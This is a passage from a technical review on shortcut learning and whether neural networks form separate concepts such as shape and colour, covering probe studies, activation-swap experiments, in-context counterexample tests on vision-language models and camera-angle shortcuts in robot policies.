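Changing the rule can expose such errors, whereas testing on more items of the same kind doesn't if the wrong names still lead to the right labels. When Bortolotti and colleagues applied the ambulance rule to simulated traffic scenes, the label score fell from 0.93 to 0.47 for an ordinary network and from 0.90 to 0.81 for the CLIP-based classifier. They regard labelling the concepts as the only general way to rule out reasoning shortcuts. With squares and circles, this would mean training the network with labels for each object's shape and colour, on images where the two vary separately.

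### Separate on familiar combinations, mixed on new ones

A network can also encode shape and colour separately in every combination it has seen, yet encode a new combination incorrectly. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues trained networks to redraw one picture with a single property, such as shape, taken from another. This task encourages separate encodings, and the networks they examined typically scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of disentanglement.

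The researchers left whole ranges of attribute combinations out of training. In one dataset, the training images included pills in colours such as red and orange, and other shapes in every colour, but no blue or purple pills. When given a blue pill to reproduce, a typical network drew a blue object of the wrong shape, such as a sphere. In another dataset, squares never appeared on the right-hand side during training, and a network given an image with a square on that side drew an ellipse in the correct place.

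The network's internal encodings of unfamiliar combinations had shifted towards those of familiar ones, so the error arose before the part of the network that draws the picture. The same thing happened when Montero and colleagues removed the drawing task and trained networks to report the true shape, colour and position directly.

The networks succeeded when the two attributes affected different pixels, such as the colours of a floor and a wall. A network can handle that case by learning each region separately. When shape and colour belong to the same object, the value of each pixel depends on both, and the network has to learn how they combine. Except for the coloured digits, the evidence from last-layer retraining comes from the easier case, since a bird and its background or the two halves of an image occupy different pixels.

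A fair test of separate concepts should therefore withhold some combinations from the network as well as the probe. Montero and colleagues' results also fit Uselis and colleagues' finding that networks trained from scratch had to be trained on most combinations before their encodings became sums of parts.

### Swapping one attribute inside a network

The best evidence that a network can encode shape and colour separately, and use both, comes from Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. They trained vision transformers to decide whether two objects, which came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, matched in both. Transformers that started from CLIP or DINOv2 got at least 97% of test images right.

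Instead of deleting an attribute, the researchers replaced it:

1. They took an image of two objects that differed only in shape, for which the correct answer was "different".
2. They searched the network's activations for a subspace, a set of directions, that held the shape of an object.
3. They replaced the contents of that subspace with the contents from another image, so that the two encoded shapes now matched.
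4. They checked whether the network's answer changed to "same".

Swapping shape information in the early layers of both pretrained networks changed the answer as it should, and the same procedure worked for colour. The researchers could change either attribute without affecting the other. From about layer 5, the swaps worked no better than chance, apparently because the networks had already compared the objects and stored the result elsewhere.

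Searching for the subspaces is a form of training, and critics have warned that it can find directions the network doesn't normally use. Lepori and colleagues followed recommended precautions, and a control experiment supported their interpretation. They also inserted encodings that belonged to no single object. Sums of two real encodings worked well in early layers and blends of two worked to some extent, but random numbers never worked. The comparison was therefore more general than a list of memorised objects, though not completely abstract.

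Next, they trained six transformers on data in which each shape came in only two of the 16 colours, so at most 32 of the 256 combinations appeared. Where the swaps worked better, accuracy was also higher on new combinations and on new shapes and colours. But accuracy on familiar combinations rose too, so both trends could simply reflect a network that was better overall.

An experiment with a transformer trained from scratch gives some causal evidence. The researchers added a penalty that pushed shape and colour into different halves of the activations at one layer. In another version, a penalty made the network attend within each object before comparing the two objects.

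| Training | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Penalty for mixing shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Penalty for comparing objects too early | 93.9% | 92.3% |

Separating the attributes helped, but controlling the order of processing helped more with new combinations. On a harder task, deciding whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, separating the attributes was not enough. The network needed both penalties to do well, and with both it reached 77.4% on new combinations.

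### Pairing in the data that train the probe

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how strongly two concepts can be correlated in the training data for probes and similar tools before the tools stop separating them. They generated about 382,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then strengthened the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, and trained probes and sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models. The language models stayed the same, so the experiment tested the tools, not what a model learns from confounded data.

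Probes and one kind of autoencoder worked about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. Another kind, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, was unaffected even at a correlation of 1. Probes were still the most accurate method up to 0.9.

For two shapes and two colours in equal numbers, the correlation is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of images with the usual pairing. So a correlation of 0.5 means 25% of the images are counterexamples. A set with 2% counterexamples has a correlation of 0.96, well into the range where probes did worse. If the result carries over from sentences to images, a probe for shape needs a far more balanced training set than the network it examines does.

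Mueller and colleagues then tested whether concepts that looked separate could be changed separately. Most units in the autoencoders responded to a single concept. The researchers strengthened the unit most closely linked to each concept, then divided the effect on that concept by the sum of the effects on all the others. A score below 1 means the side effects were larger in total than the intended effect. The average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. Each sum covers seven to nine other values, so a single side effect could still be small, but the units were much less selective than they had appeared.

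Strong correlations in the training data don't explain the low scores, which were often just as low at a correlation of 0.1 as at 0.9. Changing two units at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so two units can act independently even when each affects several concepts.

### Whether networks learn disentangled concepts

The results differ by claim, and a dash marks a claim that the study did not test directly:

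| Study | Gives the intended answer | Target is readable | Can be removed or changed alone | Changing it changes the output as it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovering and Pavlick | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, perfect pairing | No | In most tasks | – | – |
| Chew and Wang, after retraining | – | Yes | Partly | – |
| Park, Okawa and colleagues | In some runs | – | Yes | Yes |
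| Bortolotti and colleagues | Often | Poorly | – | – |
| Montero and colleagues, new combinations | No | Poorly | – | – |
| Lepori and colleagues, CLIP and DINOv2 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Mueller and colleagues | – | Yes | Poorly | Partly |

The main evidence for disentangled concepts is Lepori and colleagues' swaps, because they changed the network's answers and not just a probe's output. Lovering and Pavlick's negative result is a weaker objection than it seems, because they deleted attributes from each network's final output, whereas Lepori and colleagues found the separate encodings in the first few layers and could no longer use them in later layers. A network that separates shape and colour early and then combines them would produce both results. However, the two studies used different tasks, and nobody has confirmed this explanation by running both tests on the same network.

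The failures that Montero and colleagues report are harder to explain away. Their networks were small and had no pretraining, and Lepori and colleagues' results support the view that large pretrained networks do better. But a network pretrained on an enormous collection of images has probably seen most everyday combinations of shape and colour, so its success on a combination missing from a small later training set doesn't show that it could handle one it had never seen.

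The training task also matters. Lepori and colleagues' networks had to compare both shape and colour to answer correctly, so training rewarded them for encoding both. Training on only red squares and blue circles does not reward encoding both, so a pretrained network's result may depend largely on what it had learned beforehand.

On this evidence, some pretrained networks learn separate and usable concepts of shape and colour, at least in their early layers. For networks trained from scratch on paired data, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the target is often readable, though not for some hard targets. None of these studies tested all four claims as the number of counterexamples increased. Repeating Lepori and colleagues' swaps on networks trained with 0, 20, 200 and 500 counterexamples would show whether a network starts to follow shape because it has formed a new concept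 or because it gives more weight to one it already had.

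## Running the test on pretrained language, vision and robot models

A pretrained model can usually name shapes and colours before the test begins, so counterexamples mainly change which attribute it relies on and do little to teach it what a square is. The threshold therefore measures the strength of the model's existing bias towards one attribute.

The tester also no longer knows how many counterexamples the model has seen. Pretraining may have included thousands of blue squares or hardly any, and outsiders can rarely count them. A threshold of 20 therefore leaves out any counterexamples the model saw in pretraining.

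A tester can supply the counterexamples in several ways, and each gives the threshold a different meaning:

| Route | What changes in the model | What the threshold counts |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Nothing permanent | Examples that change the answers given with that prompt |
| Training only the representation of a new word | One list of numbers per word | Examples that link the word to an attribute the model already encodes |
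| Ordinary fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | Examples that change the model's encoding, its preferences or both |

Whatever the route, the tester should first check that the model can name the shape and the colour of each test object separately.

### Invented names

Familiar words bring associations from pretraining, so testers use invented ones such as "dax" and "fep". For a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, a test in the prompt could run as follows:

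1. Show eight red cubes named "dax" and eight blue spheres named "fep", in random order.
2. Show a blue cube and ask which of the two names fits. Do the same with a red sphere.
3. Replace 1, 2, 4 and then 8 of the 16 examples with counterexamples, such as a blue cube named "dax".
4. Repeat each count with several different selections and orders of examples, which vary the result much as random seeds do in training.

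The measurement is coarse because a single counterexample among 16 examples is already 6% of them. When eight of the 16 are counterexamples, four for each name, colour no longer predicts the name.

In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) ran the test without counterexamples. They photographed toys in ten shapes and four colours, so the pictures could not have been in any model's training data. They showed Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a Claude model one object of each name, such as a green cube called "dax" and a yellow sphere called "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. The models tended to follow shape, unlike most image networks trained from scratch. The preference was weaker when written descriptions replaced the photographs, though the models followed shape more when the descriptions mentioned shape first.

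A further experiment showed Gemini three objects with the same name and shape but different colours. These examples should rule out colour as the basis for the name. There was slight evidence that they moved the model towards shape, but the results were too inconsistent to give a threshold.

Asking "Is this a dax?" is riskier than offering two names. When Allen and colleagues described three matching objects in words, GPT-4o and Claude did not extend the name to anything that matched in only one attribute. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *Would you still call this Dax?* As a check, they showed Qwen2-VL pairs of unrelated objects and asked it to rate, out of 7, how far it agreed that both could have the same invented name. It answered 6 in 30% of cases. A model with such a strong bias towards agreement would accept a blue cube as a "dax" whether or not it had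 learned anything about shape.

Tür and colleagues also found that how often a model uses an invented name depends as much on the object as on the word. They gave invented names to 30 familiar objects, 30 hybrids (such as a cross between a boar and a toaster) and 30 objects with no real counterpart, and tested five models. The models used the new name least for familiar objects, where it competed with an existing one. "Dax" may therefore work better for an unfamiliar shape than for a cube.

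The same models tolerated changes of colour much better than changes of shape. When the researchers tinted an object, all but one model's ratings stayed close to 7, but ratings fell to between 1 and 2 after repeated removal of parts. This fits a bias towards shape, although tinting an object and removing several limbs are not changes of equal size. Thirty human participants ranked the kinds of change in a similar order but rejected the altered shapes much sooner.

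### Training only the new words

Fine-tuning normally changes many weights at once, so a tester cannot easily tell whether the model has improved its encoding of shape or only relies on it more. Studdiford and Misra (2026) avoided this problem in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* by adding two new words to the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. Each word started as a random *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. They trained only these two embeddings, using 30 captioned pictures. One word went with pictures of a single creature and the other with pictures of several, while the captions were otherwise identical.

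The models then had to choose between singular and plural verbs in new sentences. Across 50 random starts, they did better than chance, though worse than with real nouns. The new embeddings had moved towards those of real singular and plural nouns, so the training had linked the new words to a distinction the models already made.

Studdiford and Misra tested grammatical number, but the same procedure would suit shape and colour. A tester could train one new word on 15 red squares and another on 15 blue circles, then replace some of these with counterexamples. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it cannot develop a better shape detector during the test. If it begins to follow shape, the new word must have become linked to something the model could already detect. The resulting threshold would be easy to interpret but would apply narrowly, since ordinary fine-tuning also gives the model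 far more room to memorise exceptions.

### Prompts that work against pretraining

Some pairings can be tested without invented words because models already learned them in pretraining, such as that stop signs are octagonal and peacocks have two legs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested such pairings with pictures that broke them, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign and a three-legged peacock. The questions covered an animal's colour and number of legs, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faced, and the position of one object relative to another. The main set had 650 ordinary images and 510 edited ones.

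Each prompt contained 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 worked examples of the same task. The researchers balanced the answers so that a model could not improve by learning which answer was most common. They used ten different sets of examples for each task and number of examples. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, from no examples to 16 for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

| Task | 32 billion parameters, edited images | Ordinary images | 235 billion parameters, edited images | Ordinary images |
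|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +12.3 | 0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| All five tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 | +27.2 | +2.9 |

The gains came almost entirely on the edited images. If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, performance should have improved on both kinds of image. The exact size of the gains is less certain, because weighting the five task gains by the stated numbers of edited images gives 17.6 points for the smaller model and 22.6 for the larger, not 15.1 and 27.2.

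Other models of about 30 billion parameters improved too. With 16 examples, Qwen3.5 rose from 44.1% to 74.5% on ordinary and edited images together, and Gemma-4 rose from 75.2% to 86.6%. The smallest Qwen3-VL models gained less, and shuffling the labels of their examples made little difference, which suggests that they were hardly using the examples' content. The study tested only models with publicly available weights, so it gives no figures for the leading closed models.

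To find the source of the errors inside the models, Wang and colleagues then identified the parts of each image's encoding that supported the usual answer, such as those that decoded to "peacock", and blocked them while the model answered. With no examples in the prompt, this raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 15.0 points on colour and 6.2 on shape. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts had less effect. Evidently the model had already detected the colour, but the animal's identity was overriding it.

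Examples did not supply a missing ability. When the researchers asked for the number of simple shapes in pictures containing 8 to 16 of them, with no familiar object to bias the answer, examples helped for some numbers and hurt for others.

The study doesn't give a counterexample threshold, because the prompts mixed ordinary and edited images in roughly equal numbers. The number of counterexamples therefore rose with prompt length, from about eight in 16 examples to about 16 in 32. Measuring a threshold would require keeping the prompt at 16 examples and varying the number of edited ones from 0 to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The question also told the model which attribute to report, unlike in the test with squares and circles, so the examples only had to stop it from giving the usual answer. When the question uses "dax", the examples also have to show what the word means.

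The choice of examples may explain some disagreement between studies. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier work found little benefit from examples because its prompts had too few of them and too little variety in the answers. Testers can pick examples to suit each question, as *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) does, but a threshold measured that way would include the benefit of the selection.

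### Concept Hacking

*Evaluating Multi-modal Language Models Through Concept Hacking* applies the conflict test to basic knowledge of the physical and social world. The researchers changed a question's image so that the right answer flipped, and kept the irrelevant details the same. In one pair, the original picture shows a bridge of constant width running into the distance, and the altered picture shows a bridge that actually tapers. A model that always answers "constant width" because bridges usually don't taper gets the original right and the altered version wrong.

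*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024), which describes the method in detail, tested 209 models on 45 such pairs covering nine abilities. None came close to human performance. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions. Others did the reverse, as a model would if it always treated the narrowing in the picture as real. Most scored above chance on both versions, but almost none did equally well on the two. Larger models were not reliably better.

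Scoring below chance on altered images is good evidence of a shortcut. Answering a single pair correctly is much weaker evidence, because a model that guesses between two options gets both versions right a quarter of the time. With 45 pairs, the standard error of a model's accuracy is about 7 points near 50%, so modest differences between models could easily be due to chance.

Concept Hacking shows which answer a model gives before the tester adds any counterexamples, which is the starting point of a threshold curve. It does not show how many counterexamples it would take to change that answer. Some of the failures may be easy to correct, since adding a short description of the concept to the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6% on the wider set of questions from which the pairs came. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not hold for current models.

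### Earlier work on language models

The text version of the prompt test dates back to GPT-3. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave the model 16 labelled examples in which two attributes predicted the label equally well. In one set, every "1" was a positive film review and every "0" a negative restaurant review. The label the model then gave a positive restaurant review showed whether it was using sentiment or subject, and it nearly always used sentiment.

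On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on superficial attributes, such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions relied more on meaning. Si and colleagues tried to push both versions towards one attribute or the other, including by replacing half of the examples with counterexamples.

For the instruction-trained version, they report these averages when the intended attribute was the less usual one, such as subject or length:

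| Change to the prompt | Answers that matched the intended attribute |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Eight of 16 examples replaced with counterexamples | 51.6% |
| A written instruction | 54.7% |
| Meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% |
| An explanation after each example | 64.3% |

In the second row, the unwanted attribute predicted the labels no better than chance, but the model still followed it on 48% of conflict items. The average also combines very different results. Eight counterexamples raised the model's score from 39.5% to 85.4% when it had to separate government documents from telephone conversations, but only from 34.7% to 35.4% when it had to detect whether a sentence contained a negation. No single threshold would therefore have been useful, even for one model and one prompt length.

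Si and colleagues stopped at 16 examples because the models of the time could not take much more text. Wang and colleagues' models handled 32 examples with images, and the larger ones kept improving from 16 to 32. The newer results also suggest that the largest models respond better to examples that contradict what they would otherwise predict, although the two studies used different tasks.

Another experiment that year tested reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, rather than learning from the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, GPT-2 had to continue a film review in a positive tone if the prompt had the target attribute and a negative tone if it did not. In one task, the target was a rating above six out of ten and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating.

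The researchers measured how easily a probe could extract each attribute, then varied the share of counterexamples in training. When the target was easiest to extract, the model needed no counterexamples to perform well on prompts containing only the shortcut. On three tasks with targets that were harder to extract, it needed shares of 1%, 5% and 50%.

These figures cover only half of a conflict test, because all the counterexamples contained the shortcut without the target. This is like adding red circles but no blue squares. On prompts with the target alone, most of the models with hard targets still failed. The 50% figure is especially doubtful because, at that share, the target was absent from 75% of the training prompts, so a model could do well by always writing something negative. The model seems to have done roughly that, since its reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both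 attributes. Designers should add both kinds of counterexample in equal numbers and report the two scores separately.

The researchers used GPT-2, which was already old, and trained on one shortcut at a time. The link between extraction and behaviour has held up better than the exact shares. Wang and colleagues' models also shifted to the visible evidence where they could read it reliably, and otherwise gained little.

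### Robots that follow the camera angle

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Here the instruction is the target, and something in the scene, such as the camera angle, is the shortcut. If the instruction is always "pick up the cup" when the camera is on the left, the model can produce the right movements without using the instruction.

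Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings, relied on shortcuts. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three reached for a can of coke, which was the task in a different part of the collection. The parts come from separate laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks, so the surroundings are a strong clue to the task.

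Xing and colleagues describe the problem with a formula. Suppose that a dataset has two equally large parts that share no tasks and no camera angles, and that task and angle vary independently within each part. The angle then carries exactly one bit of information about the task, namely which part it belongs to. Divided by the average total information in task and angle, this gives

4/(*C* + 4)

where *C* adds up the variety of tasks and of angles within each part, in bits. With one task and one angle in each part, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1. With five equally common tasks in each part, *C* is about 4.6 and the measure falls to 0.46. The angle still gives away one bit, but that bit no longer settles which of the five tasks to do, so the robot has to use the instruction.

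In simulation, more variety within the two parts and smaller differences between them generally reduced reliance on the shortcut. The models stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. A tester who requires the robot to succeed will therefore report a higher threshold than one who only requires it to stop using the shortcut.

The researchers also trained a real robot arm using a pretrained model called π0. One object and its instruction appeared only from the first camera position, and another only from the second. They then added recordings of a third object from both positions, or used an image generator to show each existing scene from the other position.

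| Training data | Shortcut score (0 is best) | Success when the pairing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera position each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third object added, from both positions | 0 | 0.75 |
| Generated views added | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object worked even though the first two kept their original camera positions. It connected the two halves of the data, much as a shared colour connects two shapes in the proof about combinations. Adding more camera positions did not help by itself. When Xing and colleagues went from two positions to ten in simulation but gave each task its own positions, success on new pairings fell to zero for the model they tested.

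The experiment with the third object doesn't give a threshold, because the researchers added all its recordings at once and did not report results for 1, 5 or 20 of them. People also assigned the shortcut scores by watching the robot, so some scores could be wrong.

### Removing the visual cue

The same recordings can produce a strong shortcut in one robot model and none in another. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (October 2026) showed this in *When Listening Becomes Easier* with two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own angle. When they swapped the angles, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never attempted the wrong task, but it completed the right one in only 10% of trials. Judged by success rate alone, the two models would have looked almost equally bad. Replacing the pretrained vision-language model inside SmolVLA was enough to bring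 the shortcut back.

They also found a way to predict the shortcut without running the robot. They compared the model's internal activations on a crossed example with its average activations for the two familiar pairings, one with the same instruction and the other with the same camera angle. Across 21 combinations of model and angle, models whose activations were closer to the pairing with the same angle tended to do the wrong task more often (a rank correlation of 0.83). A tester could use this measure to track a model's preference as counterexamples are added, before its actions change.

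Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds no counterexamples to the training data. During training, a small extra classifier learns to predict the task from the image features alone, while the part of the model that produces those features learns to make that prediction harder. The visual signal keeps changing, so the instruction becomes a more reliable way to identify the task. For π0, the rate of performing the wrong task fell from 99% to 0%, and success on crossed combinations rose from 0% to 48%. A newer version, π0.5, improved in only two of three training runs, and its success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%.

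A test on a physical robot used colour as the shortcut. In training, a green cup always went to the right and a purple cup to the left. In a harder version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. The table gives results on crossed combinations, with 40 trials per row and condition.

| Shortcut | Model | Success without scrubbing | Success with scrubbing | Wrong task without scrubbing | Wrong task with scrubbing |
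|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 77.5% | 95% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 57.5% | 87.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 47.5% | 92.5% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Colour alone was a weak shortcut here, and SmolVLA followed the instruction most of the time even with no counterexamples. The researchers trained each model only once per condition, so the table does not show how much results vary between runs.

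After scrubbing, probes in the simulated experiments could still decode the task from the image features, so the models had kept the visual information but stopped using it.

Task scrubbing would probably not work on the red squares and blue circles. The robot receives the target in words and the shortcut in the image, so a penalty on everything in the image that reveals the task leaves the target intact. With the squares and circles, shape and colour are both in the image and both reveal the label, so the same penalty would suppress both. Gerigk and colleagues also kept counterexamples out of the training data but still needed some for tuning, because they chose the strength of the penalty by checking how each model did on crossed combinations.
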